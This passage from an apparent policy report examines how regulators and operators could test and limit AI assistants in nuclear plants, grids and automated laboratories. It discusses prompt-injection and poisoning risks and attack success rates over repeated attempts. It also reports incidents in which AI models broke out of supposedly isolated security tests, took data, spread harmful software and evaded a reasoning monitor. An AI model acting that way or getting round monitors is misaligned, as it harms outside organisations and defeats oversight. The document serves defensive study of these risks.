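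American rules are more detailed. A plant's owner can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but needs approval if, for example, a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. The owner assesses this first, and the NRC can inspect the assessment later. A separate rule allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, so a model could not operate them under the ordinary rules.

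These gates are hard to apply to AI because, as the three regulators acknowledge, nobody has a method to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. An American owner would therefore struggle to show that a model connected to safety equipment had only a minimal effect on the likelihood of malfunction. The regulators also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. They would prefer operators to use the simplest suitable technology and surround the AI with conventional systems that limit what it can do.

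Their paper covers deliberate attack only briefly. They note that attackers may be able to alter an AI system's behaviour through its training data, and that there are probably more ways to attack it than to attack conventional software. They suggest monitoring for attempts at manipulation, but they do not ask for a test against an attacker or specify what resources the attacker should have. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and if one of the three accepts a use, the others may still reject it.

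### What the nuclear regulators have done since

ONR has gone furthest in working through real applications. In its seven-month project *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), it discussed possible uses of AI with nuclear companies and other regulators. One was a system that would examine radiographs of welds. A human radiographer would review every weld in which the system found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared.

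The weld system's target is the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detecting serious defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence. A test on 29 defective welds would be enough if the system caught every defect, because a system that caught fewer than 90% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). This test measures ordinary performance well, but it does not cover tampering. People would check only some of the cleared welds, so they could also miss a defect that someone had deliberately hidden from the system.

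ONR considers AI systems "uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks" and deals with this mainly through the supply chain. It wants operators to vet suppliers thoroughly and track where data, models and software come from. This helps against poisoning, which often enters through a supplier. It would not protect a language model from a misleading email that arrives after installation, but that problem did not come up in this project because its systems don't read instructions. The project examined four topics in depth: the requirements for the AI, whether it meets them, monitoring after deployment, and how people work with it.

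Another system in the project would pick out particular items from mixed radioactive waste. The AI currently detects about 80% of them. The manual process combines careful inspection with radiation checks and puts nothing in the wrong category. The companies hope to match that record by using a separate gamma detector to check each item the AI identifies. The detector can correct a wrong identification, but the result also depends on where the missed items go. A miss mostly costs money if the item stays with the more dangerous waste, but it could be a safety problem if the item goes with the less dangerous waste. Testing only the model would show the 80% detection rate, but a regulator who knows the process can also ask where the missed items go.

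ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with its rules, but it stresses that the report isn't a formal regulatory position. For now, it expects each application to define its own evidence. The findings also apply to fairly easy cases, in which a model performs a single task and does not change after training. ONR notes that generative AI can be harder to validate. The consultancy Adelard judges in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) that it will probably be infeasible in most cases to show that a system is safe if it keeps learning in service.

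Adelard's route map schedules the use of AI in nuclear control rooms for its last phase, three to ten years away, and describes the industry as still early in the first phase. That leaves time to develop a test for attacks, if regulators want one.

In the United States, the NRC had its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides reviewed to see how well they fit AI, and concluded that the framework is "generally sufficient" but needs clarification in places. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the review found potential gaps in 71 guides. Some guides, for example, assume that a person will carry out an action. Nuclear Engineering International reports that guides on radiation safety imply that only certified professionals can perform certain tasks, which limits which tasks a company could give to a language model.

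The review proposed new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and computations and predictions. These are useful but mainly concern accidental failure, and an attacker can reliably trigger events that would otherwise be rare. The NRC's working group put new regulations among its least preferred options, along with leaving everything unchanged and relying on outside standards. Dennis admits that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

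The NRC has also taken part in a practice review of an AI application. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025), in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, describe how Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. The AI looked for faults in equipment that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. The evaluators proposed a checklist that grades an application from 1 to 4 on each of five properties. For safety and security, the levels from lowest to highest are "unknown", awareness of vulnerabilities, "quantified vulnerability" and high confidence in the system's integrity.

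This is the closest any of the three regulators has come to asking for evidence about attacks on a model. The full evaluation also covers whether someone could subvert the model or its infrastructure, for example by poisoning data or tampering with the model. But the checklist does not define what an applicant should quantify or how much vulnerability is acceptable. Vilim and colleagues list themes from the evaluators' follow-up questions, which include accuracy, faulty sensors and when to recalibrate, but not attacks. They leave it to future work to derive the required accuracy from the AI's effect on the safety of the whole system. The team presented a draft of the full report in March 2026, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

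Slides from May (NRC, 2026) describe a graded approach for systems that monitor the condition of equipment. The amount of scrutiny depends on how important the component is to safety, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what a failure would cause, and how proven the technology is, but the slides do not list an attacker as a factor.

The NRC does have a separate cybersecurity rule, in force since 2009, that requires plants to protect the computers that perform safety and security functions from attack. Plants commonly let their most critical systems send data out but accept nothing from less protected networks. This boundary would prevent a forged email from reaching a model inside it and prevent a model outside it from operating the equipment. This protection may matter more than anything the NRC has written about AI. The rules around it may change. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes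 security regulation changes* (2026) reports that on 23 June the agency proposed overhauling its security regulations.

Canada's regulator has published less about AI specifically. Baskey and Moss (2026) describe its method for deciding which of 30 new technologies it should prepare for first. The method may help the regulator direct staff time, but an operator cannot learn from it what evidence to bring.

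Regulators, plant operators and technologists from several countries also worked through a hypothetical case in which an AI detects anomalies in a plant's live data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they concluded that technical justification remains a challenge. They also agreed that explaining an AI's output is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences. For those uses, they wanted independent barriers, such as a physics model or fixed rules, to check the AI's conclusions.

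### Electricity

The grid has a less hands-on regulator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage network. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which certified NERC for this role in 2006, approves the standards and can enforce them. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. But NERC mostly audits utilities after the fact and does not license individual control rooms.

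NERC has studied AI in real-time operations in a white paper, which creates no obligations. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, NERC noted the rapid growth of research and products and the increasing complexity of the power system. Grid operators are meanwhile going ahead with AI. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that it sees machine learning as a way to give its operators insights and recommendations during critical moments.

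The binding requirements are in NERC's cybersecurity standards, which already regulate by function. They apply to a computer if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, and they become stricter as the equipment it serves becomes more important. For example, the computers of a power plant of at least 1,500 megawatts fall into the middle of three categories. These numbers measure the equipment at stake and do not limit how often an attack on the software may succeed.

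For control centres in the highest category, the standards come very close to imposing a deployment gate. Before a utility adds a new kind of computer to the live system, it must assess the computer for vulnerabilities. It must also test significant software changes, check that software comes from a genuine source, and restrict who can connect. But the utility does the assessment itself, and the standards set no pass mark. They require the utility to document what it finds and plan how to fix it.

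These requirements cover deliberate attacks on the computer, but not on the model's judgement. A vulnerability assessment normally looks for problems such as open network ports, weak accounts and missing security updates. Like FedRAMP's checks on cloud services, it would not reveal whether a forged email could mislead the assistant.

It is also unclear whether the standards would treat the assistant as a critical system. A wrong switching order can harm the grid within 15 minutes, but the utility could argue that the assistant only makes proposals and that the harm begins when an operator accepts one. The American purchasing rules and the EU's AI Act have the same weakness. Before accepting the utility's argument, an auditor could reasonably ask how often operators reject proposals and how long they spend on each one.

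NERC also requires certified people in real-time operating positions, and a model cannot hold a certificate. This should prevent a utility from replacing its operators with an AI, though it doesn't ensure that the operators check what the AI proposes.

Updates are another difficulty. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for AI that keeps learning or changes frequently. HSI sells training, so it has some interest in making compliance sound hard, but the point seems correct. A utility must record the software on its critical computers and authorise changes. It can do this for a model stored on its own machines, but hardly for one that a supplier hosts and revises whenever it likes.

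NERC's authority also stops at the high-voltage network. State regulators oversee most of the local lines that deliver power to homes.

### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

Leaving the decision to the regulator has a more basic problem at scientific facilities, where the regulator may also own the facility. The main example is the US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan to combine federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The White House order that created the mission, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, also calls for tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing.

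The Energy Secretary must ensure that the platform meets its security requirements, including rules on classified information, supply-chain security, and federal cybersecurity standards. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the order requires "uniform and stringent" control of data and strong vetting of outside users, but that it does not refer to any new or existing regulations.

These terms cover deliberate attackers, mainly those who want to steal data, break into the platform or supply compromised components. They could also help against poisoning, since training data is harder for outsiders to corrupt if they cannot reach it. But the order does not require anyone to show that an agent resists manipulation before it controls a robot, and it sets no maximum attack success rate. An agent that reads published papers to plan experiments could pick up planted instructions even if no one has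 broken into the platform.

Mondaq's *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery* puts the order's 240-day deadline for identifying robotic laboratory capabilities in July 2026. A list of those capabilities would be a good starting point for a gate, because the Energy Department could sort the laboratories by the most harmful thing their equipment could make or release.

But the department would then be judging its own programme. It owns most of the national laboratories and largely regulates their safety itself, without an NRC licence. It requires a safety analysis for their nuclear facilities, and a review of changes similar to the NRC's, but for a robotic chemistry laboratory with no nuclear material, the main check is usually the laboratory's own hazard review under the department's general rules. The White House budget office's rules on high-impact AI add little, because they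 mostly exclude contractor-run laboratories.

The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict until the mid-1970s, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do both properly, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to the new NRC. An outside reviewer for AI-controlled experiments would follow the same logic on a much smaller scale.

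### Who checks an automated laboratory?

Most automated laboratories outside government have no general licensing body like the NRC. The law mainly regulates particular materials. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, which also vets the people who have access to them. Radioactive materials and controlled drugs require separate licences. A laboratory that uses none of these may need only ordinary safety and environmental permits, whatever its robots can make.

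Vetting people also works less well when software gives the instructions. A vetted scientist might let an AI agent plan a week of experiments and look only at the results. The scientist is still responsible, but the vetting did not test whether someone could mislead the agent.

One of the few numerical thresholds in this area is for screening synthetic DNA orders. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It initially covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA), and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026, but the White House ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025. The threshold determines which orders a supplier has to check, not how well the check must withstand a customer who tries to evade it.

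Remotely operated laboratories, often called cloud laboratories, make access easier because a customer can send a protocol over the internet for the company's robots to carry out. Laws cover particular materials, but otherwise the company largely decides which customers and experiments to accept, and it earns money from accepting them. It may not know whether a person or an AI agent wrote the protocol. Such companies have reason to be careful, since a serious accident could ruin them. But a customer refused by one company could try another, and a common rule would make that much harder.

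Big research facilities such as synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays, have a better system. Scientists apply for time on the equipment, and staff review the hazards of each experiment before it starts. An AI agent could then choose its own measurements within the approved limits, but would need a new review to use a different sample or a more dangerous procedure. A cloud laboratory could do the same, though reviewing thousands of small experiments would take more work than reviewing a few large ones.

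The table compares the checks in each setting:

| Setting | Shown before connection | Deliberate attack | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British nuclear plants | A safety case, with ONR's agreement for the most significant changes | Mainly through supply-chain checks | None for attacks; 90% detection for the weld system |
| American nuclear plants | That the change needs no NRC approval, or the approval itself | Covered for plant computers; no required test of the model | None for AI |
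| High-voltage grid | A vulnerability assessment, at the most important control centres | Covered for computers and networks | Only for the size of the equipment |
| Genesis Mission | Compliance with federal security standards | Theft, intrusion and supply chain | None for robustness |
| Cloud laboratories | What the company asks for, plus laws on particular materials | Customer and order screening | Only for the length of DNA sequences |

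### Do these regulators know enough about AI?

Critics object that regulators who understand pumps and electrical transformers are not qualified to judge a language model. The regulators partly agree. ONR writes that operators who buy AI from contractors need skills that are "currently limited within the nuclear sector", and that ONR's own staff need training too. Participants in the international exercise also wanted more overlap between nuclear and AI expertise.

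To deal with this, ONR brought in specialists from the University of York, and the NRC used Sandia for its mock review. This is probably the right way to divide the work. As with government purchasing, one expert team could test a model's general weaknesses for everyone, while each regulator judges what those weaknesses would mean at its own facilities. The regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak test, such as one that only replays old attacks.

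Sharing matters because the same model may run in many places. The three nuclear regulators warn that an AI system used at several reactors could fail at all of them for the same reason. The problem is worse across sectors. If someone finds an email that misleads the grid's assistant, a similar one may work on a water plant's assistant built on the same model. The grid's regulator has no authority over the water plant and may not know that the plant uses the model.

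Some sectors also have much weaker regulators than nuclear power. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect public water systems. Several states and two water associations challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. A regulator that could not add basic cybersecurity checks to its inspections will find it very hard to add tests of AI models. Leaving the decision to each facility's regulator would therefore protect nuclear plants, which already have the most protection, much better than small water systems.

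The regulators' other duties could also affect their judgement. ONR has a duty to help the companies it regulates grow, and one of the two aims of its project was to speed up the deployment of AI. The NRC is carrying out a presidential order to get more nuclear technology into use. These duties don't show that either regulator would approve something dangerous, and blocking every new system could also do harm, for example by keeping workers in radioactive areas that robots could clear. But the duties are a reason to have both regulators publish the attack evidence behind each approval, with sensitive details removed, so that outsiders can see how strict the regulators are.

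Laboratories without a licensing body need a different solution. Governments could extend the existing licences for dangerous materials to cover any software that controls the equipment handling them. This would be fairly quick and would cover the most dangerous experiments, but it would miss a laboratory that makes something dangerous from harmless ingredients. To cover that case, governments would have to license automated laboratories according to what their equipment can produce, and decide which agency is competent to do it.

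## The case for limiting what the model can do instead

Licensing a laboratory by what its equipment can produce already shifts attention from the model to the machinery. Some engineers would go further and give little weight to any robustness score, whoever sets it. They assume that an attacker will eventually control what the model writes, and they consider the worst he could do with it. They would remove any connection that could let him black out a city, however good the score, and would hardly care about the score if he could only waste an hour of an operator's time.

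Testers can try only the attacks they think of, and an attacker needs just one that they missed. The draft European standard offers no guarantee against all attacks, and Anthropic expects working universal jailbreaks to become public from time to time. Engineers can check a simple physical limit far more thoroughly than a language model, which accepts almost any text and so can't be tested on every input. An interlock with four on-off inputs has only 16 possible combinations, and an engineer can test them all in an afternoon.

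Facility designers already assume that sensors will break and that a tired operator will sometimes press the wrong button, so they make sure the plant can survive both. Proponents of limiting what a language model can do would treat it the same way, as another unreliable part.

### The ordinary measures

A read-only connection lets the model read data from the equipment but not send commands. This limit is harder to get around when the model runs on a separate office network and the operational network, as at many nuclear plants, sends data out but accepts nothing back. Some utilities enforce the one-way flow with a data diode, which has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow.

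If the assistant has to send something back, the utility can narrow the assistant's permissions. The utility might accept proposals for only 40 named breakers, none of which supplies a hospital, and no more than one proposal every ten minutes. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. An instruction telling the model to leave the other breakers alone is not enough, because a prompt injection might override it.

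A typical interlock on a grid stops anyone from connecting a live line to earth. The interlock needs its own sensors and logic, and the model must have no way to change either. If the interlock and the model rely on the same reading, one false reading can cause both to fail. The interlock's independence is also easy to lose. In 2017, attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the safety controllers.

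Human approval adds someone who may notice that an order makes no sense. Manual fallback lets the staff carry on without the model. It requires a quick way to disconnect the model, regular practice, and information that does not come through the model.

Each measure leaves an attacker something to try:

| Measure | What a misled assistant could still do |
| --- | --- |
| Read-only connection | Give operators a false picture of the grid |
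| Separation of networks | Mislead staff who then act on the other network |
| Narrow permissions | Misuse the orders it may still propose |
| Independent interlocks | Propose harmful orders that no rule blocks |
| Human approval | Give a convincing reason for a bad order |
| Manual fallback | Do damage before anyone disconnects it |

A sensible design combines several of these measures, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. The combination works less well if the measures share a weakness, as when an operator and an interlock both depend on the same faulty sensor.

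### What the cyber agencies recommend

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published the fullest official guidance on this approach in December 2025, with agencies from five other countries. They advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job without AI. Where AI is worth having, they prefer designs that push data out of the operational network, so that the model has no standing access to it. They also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

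The agencies expect predictive models to work close to the equipment and language models to stay mostly on business networks, using exported data. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They base this on the models' unreliability, including their tendency to make things up, so the advice would apply even if nobody attacked a model.

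The assistant in the imaginary control room would need changes to fit this advice. It could read copies of the logs from the office network, but its accepted proposals now go straight to the equipment. A cautious utility would cut that link and have the operator enter each order himself. This adds perhaps half a minute per order and makes him look at what he is ordering. It is less clear whether a switching proposal counts as a "safety decision", since most are routine but a few could endanger a repair crew.

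The agencies tell owners to set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. Operators should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors or their own senses. Owners should also ask suppliers for a way to switch off AI features. They should log the AI's actions under its own identity, which would help the many utilities that cannot now reconstruct what an AI system did.

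The agencies recommend testing as well as these limits, including regular red-teaming and trials on test equipment before a model is used in the live plant. But they set no pass mark for robustness, and their worked example leaves out attackers. In it, an imaginary company wants AI to predict failures in a generator. The company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and caps the system's use of network bandwidth at 80%. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. An attacker who fed the system false readings would more likely want it to miss a failing generator.

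All of this is voluntary. A utility that ignores the guidance breaks no rule.

### Two American plans for resilience

Pendleton and colleagues say owners should build in such limits early, before changes become too expensive. They expect AI to gradually replace human labour in infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for anyone to step in or reverse course. A control room that still has experienced switching staff can add an approval step next month, while one that let those staff go five years ago would first have to recruit and train replacements.

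They also point out that AI itself depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a supplier hosts the grid's assistant in a data centre, a large blackout could disable the assistant when operators most want help. The manual fallback therefore has to work when the data centre and the telephone network are both down.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The coalition represents companies that sell security for operational technology. It drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security industry. The recommendations cover basic cybersecurity, the use of AI to defend operational technology, and resilience during disruption. They include stronger requirements for secure design, protection for old equipment that nobody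 can patch, and more money for operators who cannot afford security, according to *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a 2026 article on the website The IT Nerd.

The coalition worries mainly about attackers who use AI, and much less about AI inside the plant. Its proposals would help with both, because a segmented network confines a misled AI assistant as well as an intruder. A law that funded these proposals would also reach small water companies that have no effective regulator, at least where the obstacle is money.

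The coalition's report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, an American cybersecurity training company, in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisation could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure probably overstates the difficulty of running without an AI assistant, because a control room that disconnects one can go back to ordinary software instead of working every switch by hand. But it can do so only if it has kept that software running and retained staff who know how to use it. An investigation into a compromised assistant could easily last longer than two days.

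### Is a robust model worth the money?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris also argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that limiting a model costs less than making it robust in many cases. They think most companies should spend on the security of the system around the model, including how they maintain, check and deploy it, before spending on the model's robustness. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the paper estimates that training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

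They support this with a simple model of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up to get a robust model. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model fails on attacks only as often as on anything else. The expected cost per input is then:

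Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models break even at z = Ap. For a model that is 95% accurate and meets attacks on 1% of its inputs, a robust replacement must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, even before counting the extra cost of training. A company that gave up two percentage points of accuracy for robustness would be worse off.

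This is persuasive for a shop that sorts customer complaints, but less so for a control room, where a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary error. Setting the two costs equal to each other gives the general break-even point:

z = Apcₐ / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

Suppose one outside email in 10,000 is hostile and the model is again 95% accurate. If a successful attack does the same harm as an ordinary error, the utility should give up no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model. If an attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the utility should accept a loss of up to 8.6 points. Raff and colleagues accept that a large difference in harm can justify a robust model, and give fraudulent loans as an example.

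The formula also helps explain why the engineers' approach works. Interlocks and narrow permissions reduce cₐ, the damage from a successful attack. If they cut the ratio of costs from 1,000 to 10, the acceptable loss of accuracy would fall back to about 0.1 points, and the utility could reasonably buy the ordinary model. The weak part of the calculation is p, because the attacker chooses how often to attack.

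Recent attacks also suggest that many operators should start with basic network security. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet. They had default passwords or none, and nothing separated them from the rest of the network. A town with devices like these would gain little from a more robust language model, because an intruder could reach the pumps without going through the model.

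Better network structure seems to help even after an intruder gets in. SANS reports that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in networks with weak internal barriers, while in well-designed networks the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". SANS sells training in this kind of defence, but the finding is what one would expect, because an intruder who has to cross several boundaries has more chances to set off an alarm.

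### Harm with no attacker

Limits on authority also guard against a model entering systems it was not meant to reach, a danger that attack tests leave out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

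In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional target. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the company had also switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that its released models have. One model took data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published harmful software, which 15 outside systems ran in the hour or so it was available. Anthropic soon reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

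At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised this view, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In Anthropic's simulated recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

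No outsider had misled any of these models, but they had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a switching assistant would break into other companies' computers. They are better evidence that a utility could wrongly believe a test copy of its assistant has no path to live breakers, or wrongly assume that the assistant would stop if it saw signs that the breakers were real. A gate that tested only resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks would catch neither mistake.

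Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose rather than through a misconfiguration. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The connection worked as the testers intended, but it allowed the model to do too much.

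Supporters of limits can fairly cite these incidents as evidence. Anthropic believes that the four in its own tests would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. But the people running the tests thought the environments were isolated. A facility can rely on a limit only if someone has checked that it is in place, for example by trying to reach the live equipment from the model's position before connecting the model. Once a limit has failed unnoticed, the outcome depends on how the model behaves. This is why Anthropic calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers.

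### Where the limits wear out

Critics of this approach accept the measures but doubt that they will stay effective for long. Human approval is the clearest example, since operators who trust an assistant check it less. The cyber agencies warn that operators can also lose the skills they need to work without it. A more accurate model makes this worse because it gives operators less practice at spotting errors. If an assistant makes 200 proposals a day, 0.1% of them are wrong, and five operators share the work, each operator will see a wrong proposal about once every 25 days.

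A utility could help by planting wrong proposals and counting how many the operators catch, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans. The count would also show when approval had stopped working. But a wrong proposal with a plausible false explanation is harder to catch than a random error. In Anthropic's investigation, an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An operator who relies on an assistant's account of why a breaker should open could be misled in the same way.

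Interlocks have a different weakness. They block only the dangers that someone foresaw. In the 2003 blackout, relays protecting individual lines disconnected those that were overloaded, which pushed more power onto neighbouring lines and caused them to disconnect too. Most of the relays worked as designed, but together they spread the blackout. An attacker might likewise find a series of switching orders that are each permitted and harmless but dangerous in combination.

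*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of such failures to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where trouble spreads fast, because nobody can foresee every combination. He also warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complicated, so his theory supports manual fallback and quick recovery, which help whatever the cause, more than it supports adding interlocks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI copes poorly with cascading failures that go beyond its training. It proposes four modes of human oversight, chosen by how complex the task is and how severe a failure would be.

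Dangers are also hard to foresee in laboratories. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, which lets AI agents operate instruments such as microscopes and robotic arms through simple commands that read or set a value. Each device's software also lists the safety limits it will enforce. A temperature limit protects the heater and the people near it, but it does not stop someone from making a dangerous substance through steps that all stay within the limits. Agents can also misjudge the physical world when no one is attacking them. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to steer Claude towards recognising that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors.

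Finally, the critics argue that permissions tend to grow. There is little direct evidence of this for AI in infrastructure, but the incentives are strong. Once an assistant has worked well for a year, a ten-minute wait between proposals looks wasteful, and the Idaho laboratory's staged plan provides for widening an assistant's authority after a good record. New connections are also getting easier to make. Anthropic reports that its standard cuts the work of integrating laboratory equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Having to hire a specialist to connect another instrument gave facilities a natural moment to reconsider, and they may soon be able to add one within hours without that pause.

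A facility probably needs little evidence about the model itself if the model is a read-only assistant whose summaries operators can check elsewhere. It needs more evidence each time it removes a limit, and the most when the model acts faster than a person can intervene. A good record under the old permissions is not enough, because attackers had less reason to attack the model when it could do less. The facility would have to find out how well the model resists someone determined to misuse its new authority, and it is not obvious that any test can measure that.

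## Whether worst-case robustness can be measured

Someone determined to misuse a model's authority will rarely give up after one failed attempt, so a robustness score means little without a number of attempts attached. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

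P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack works 1% of the time, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance and 500 have a 99% chance. A patient outsider who sends the imaginary control room one hostile email a day can make 100 attempts in a little over three months, unless the utility's monitoring stops him sooner. If the utility notices the pattern and blocks him after five emails, his chance of success stays below 5%.

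### Figures by number of attempts

Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts for several of its Claude models. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from the system card, the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. They cover the model when it operates a computer through its graphical interface. The last column of the table applies the formula to the measured rate for one attempt.

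| Model and test | Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 1 | 4.7% | – |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | – |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100 or more, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 9.4% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%, as for Opus 4.5, but even a million attempts per target would succeed against only half of them. At least one of 100 attempts against a utility in the vulnerable half would almost certainly succeed, and a utility may not know which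 half it is in.

The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and his fiftieth attempt may be much better than his first.

The newest of these figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5. In a Gray Swan test, an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but it is hard to extrapolate to an attacker who makes more attempts. If every target were equally vulnerable, each attempt would succeed about 0.13% of the time, and an attacker given 100 attempts would succeed about 13% of the time. If 2% of the targets were weak and the rest could not be breached, the success rate would stay at 2% no matter how many attempts the attacker made.

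A buyer also needs to know whether a success rate counts attempts or environments. In a test of browser use, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with its improved safeguards in place. Each figure reported from the test rests on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a few dozen attacks succeeded. Those successes could all have been in one or two badly protected environments or spread across many. The second case would be much worse for a typical user, although the success rate would be the same.

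Attack success rates also depend on the setting. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards, and VentureBeat notes that the rates for the four settings in the system card differ by a factor of about ten. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 2.09% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 33 attempts. None of the four settings is a control room, so a utility could not simply apply any of these rates, even the least favourable, to switching orders.

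### What a clean record supports

Some tests end without a single successful attack. Statisticians have a simple way to interpret such a result, known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

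(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Running n trials without a failure therefore supports, at most, the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios in its browser test. By the rule of three, the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed could still be as high as 2.3%. The upper bound is higher if the scenarios resemble one another, because the rule assumes independent trials.

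To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would have to run 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial took a skilled person ten minutes to prepare and check, that would be 5,000 hours of work. Automated attacks take much less labor, but they only help if they are about as effective as the attacks the facility expects.

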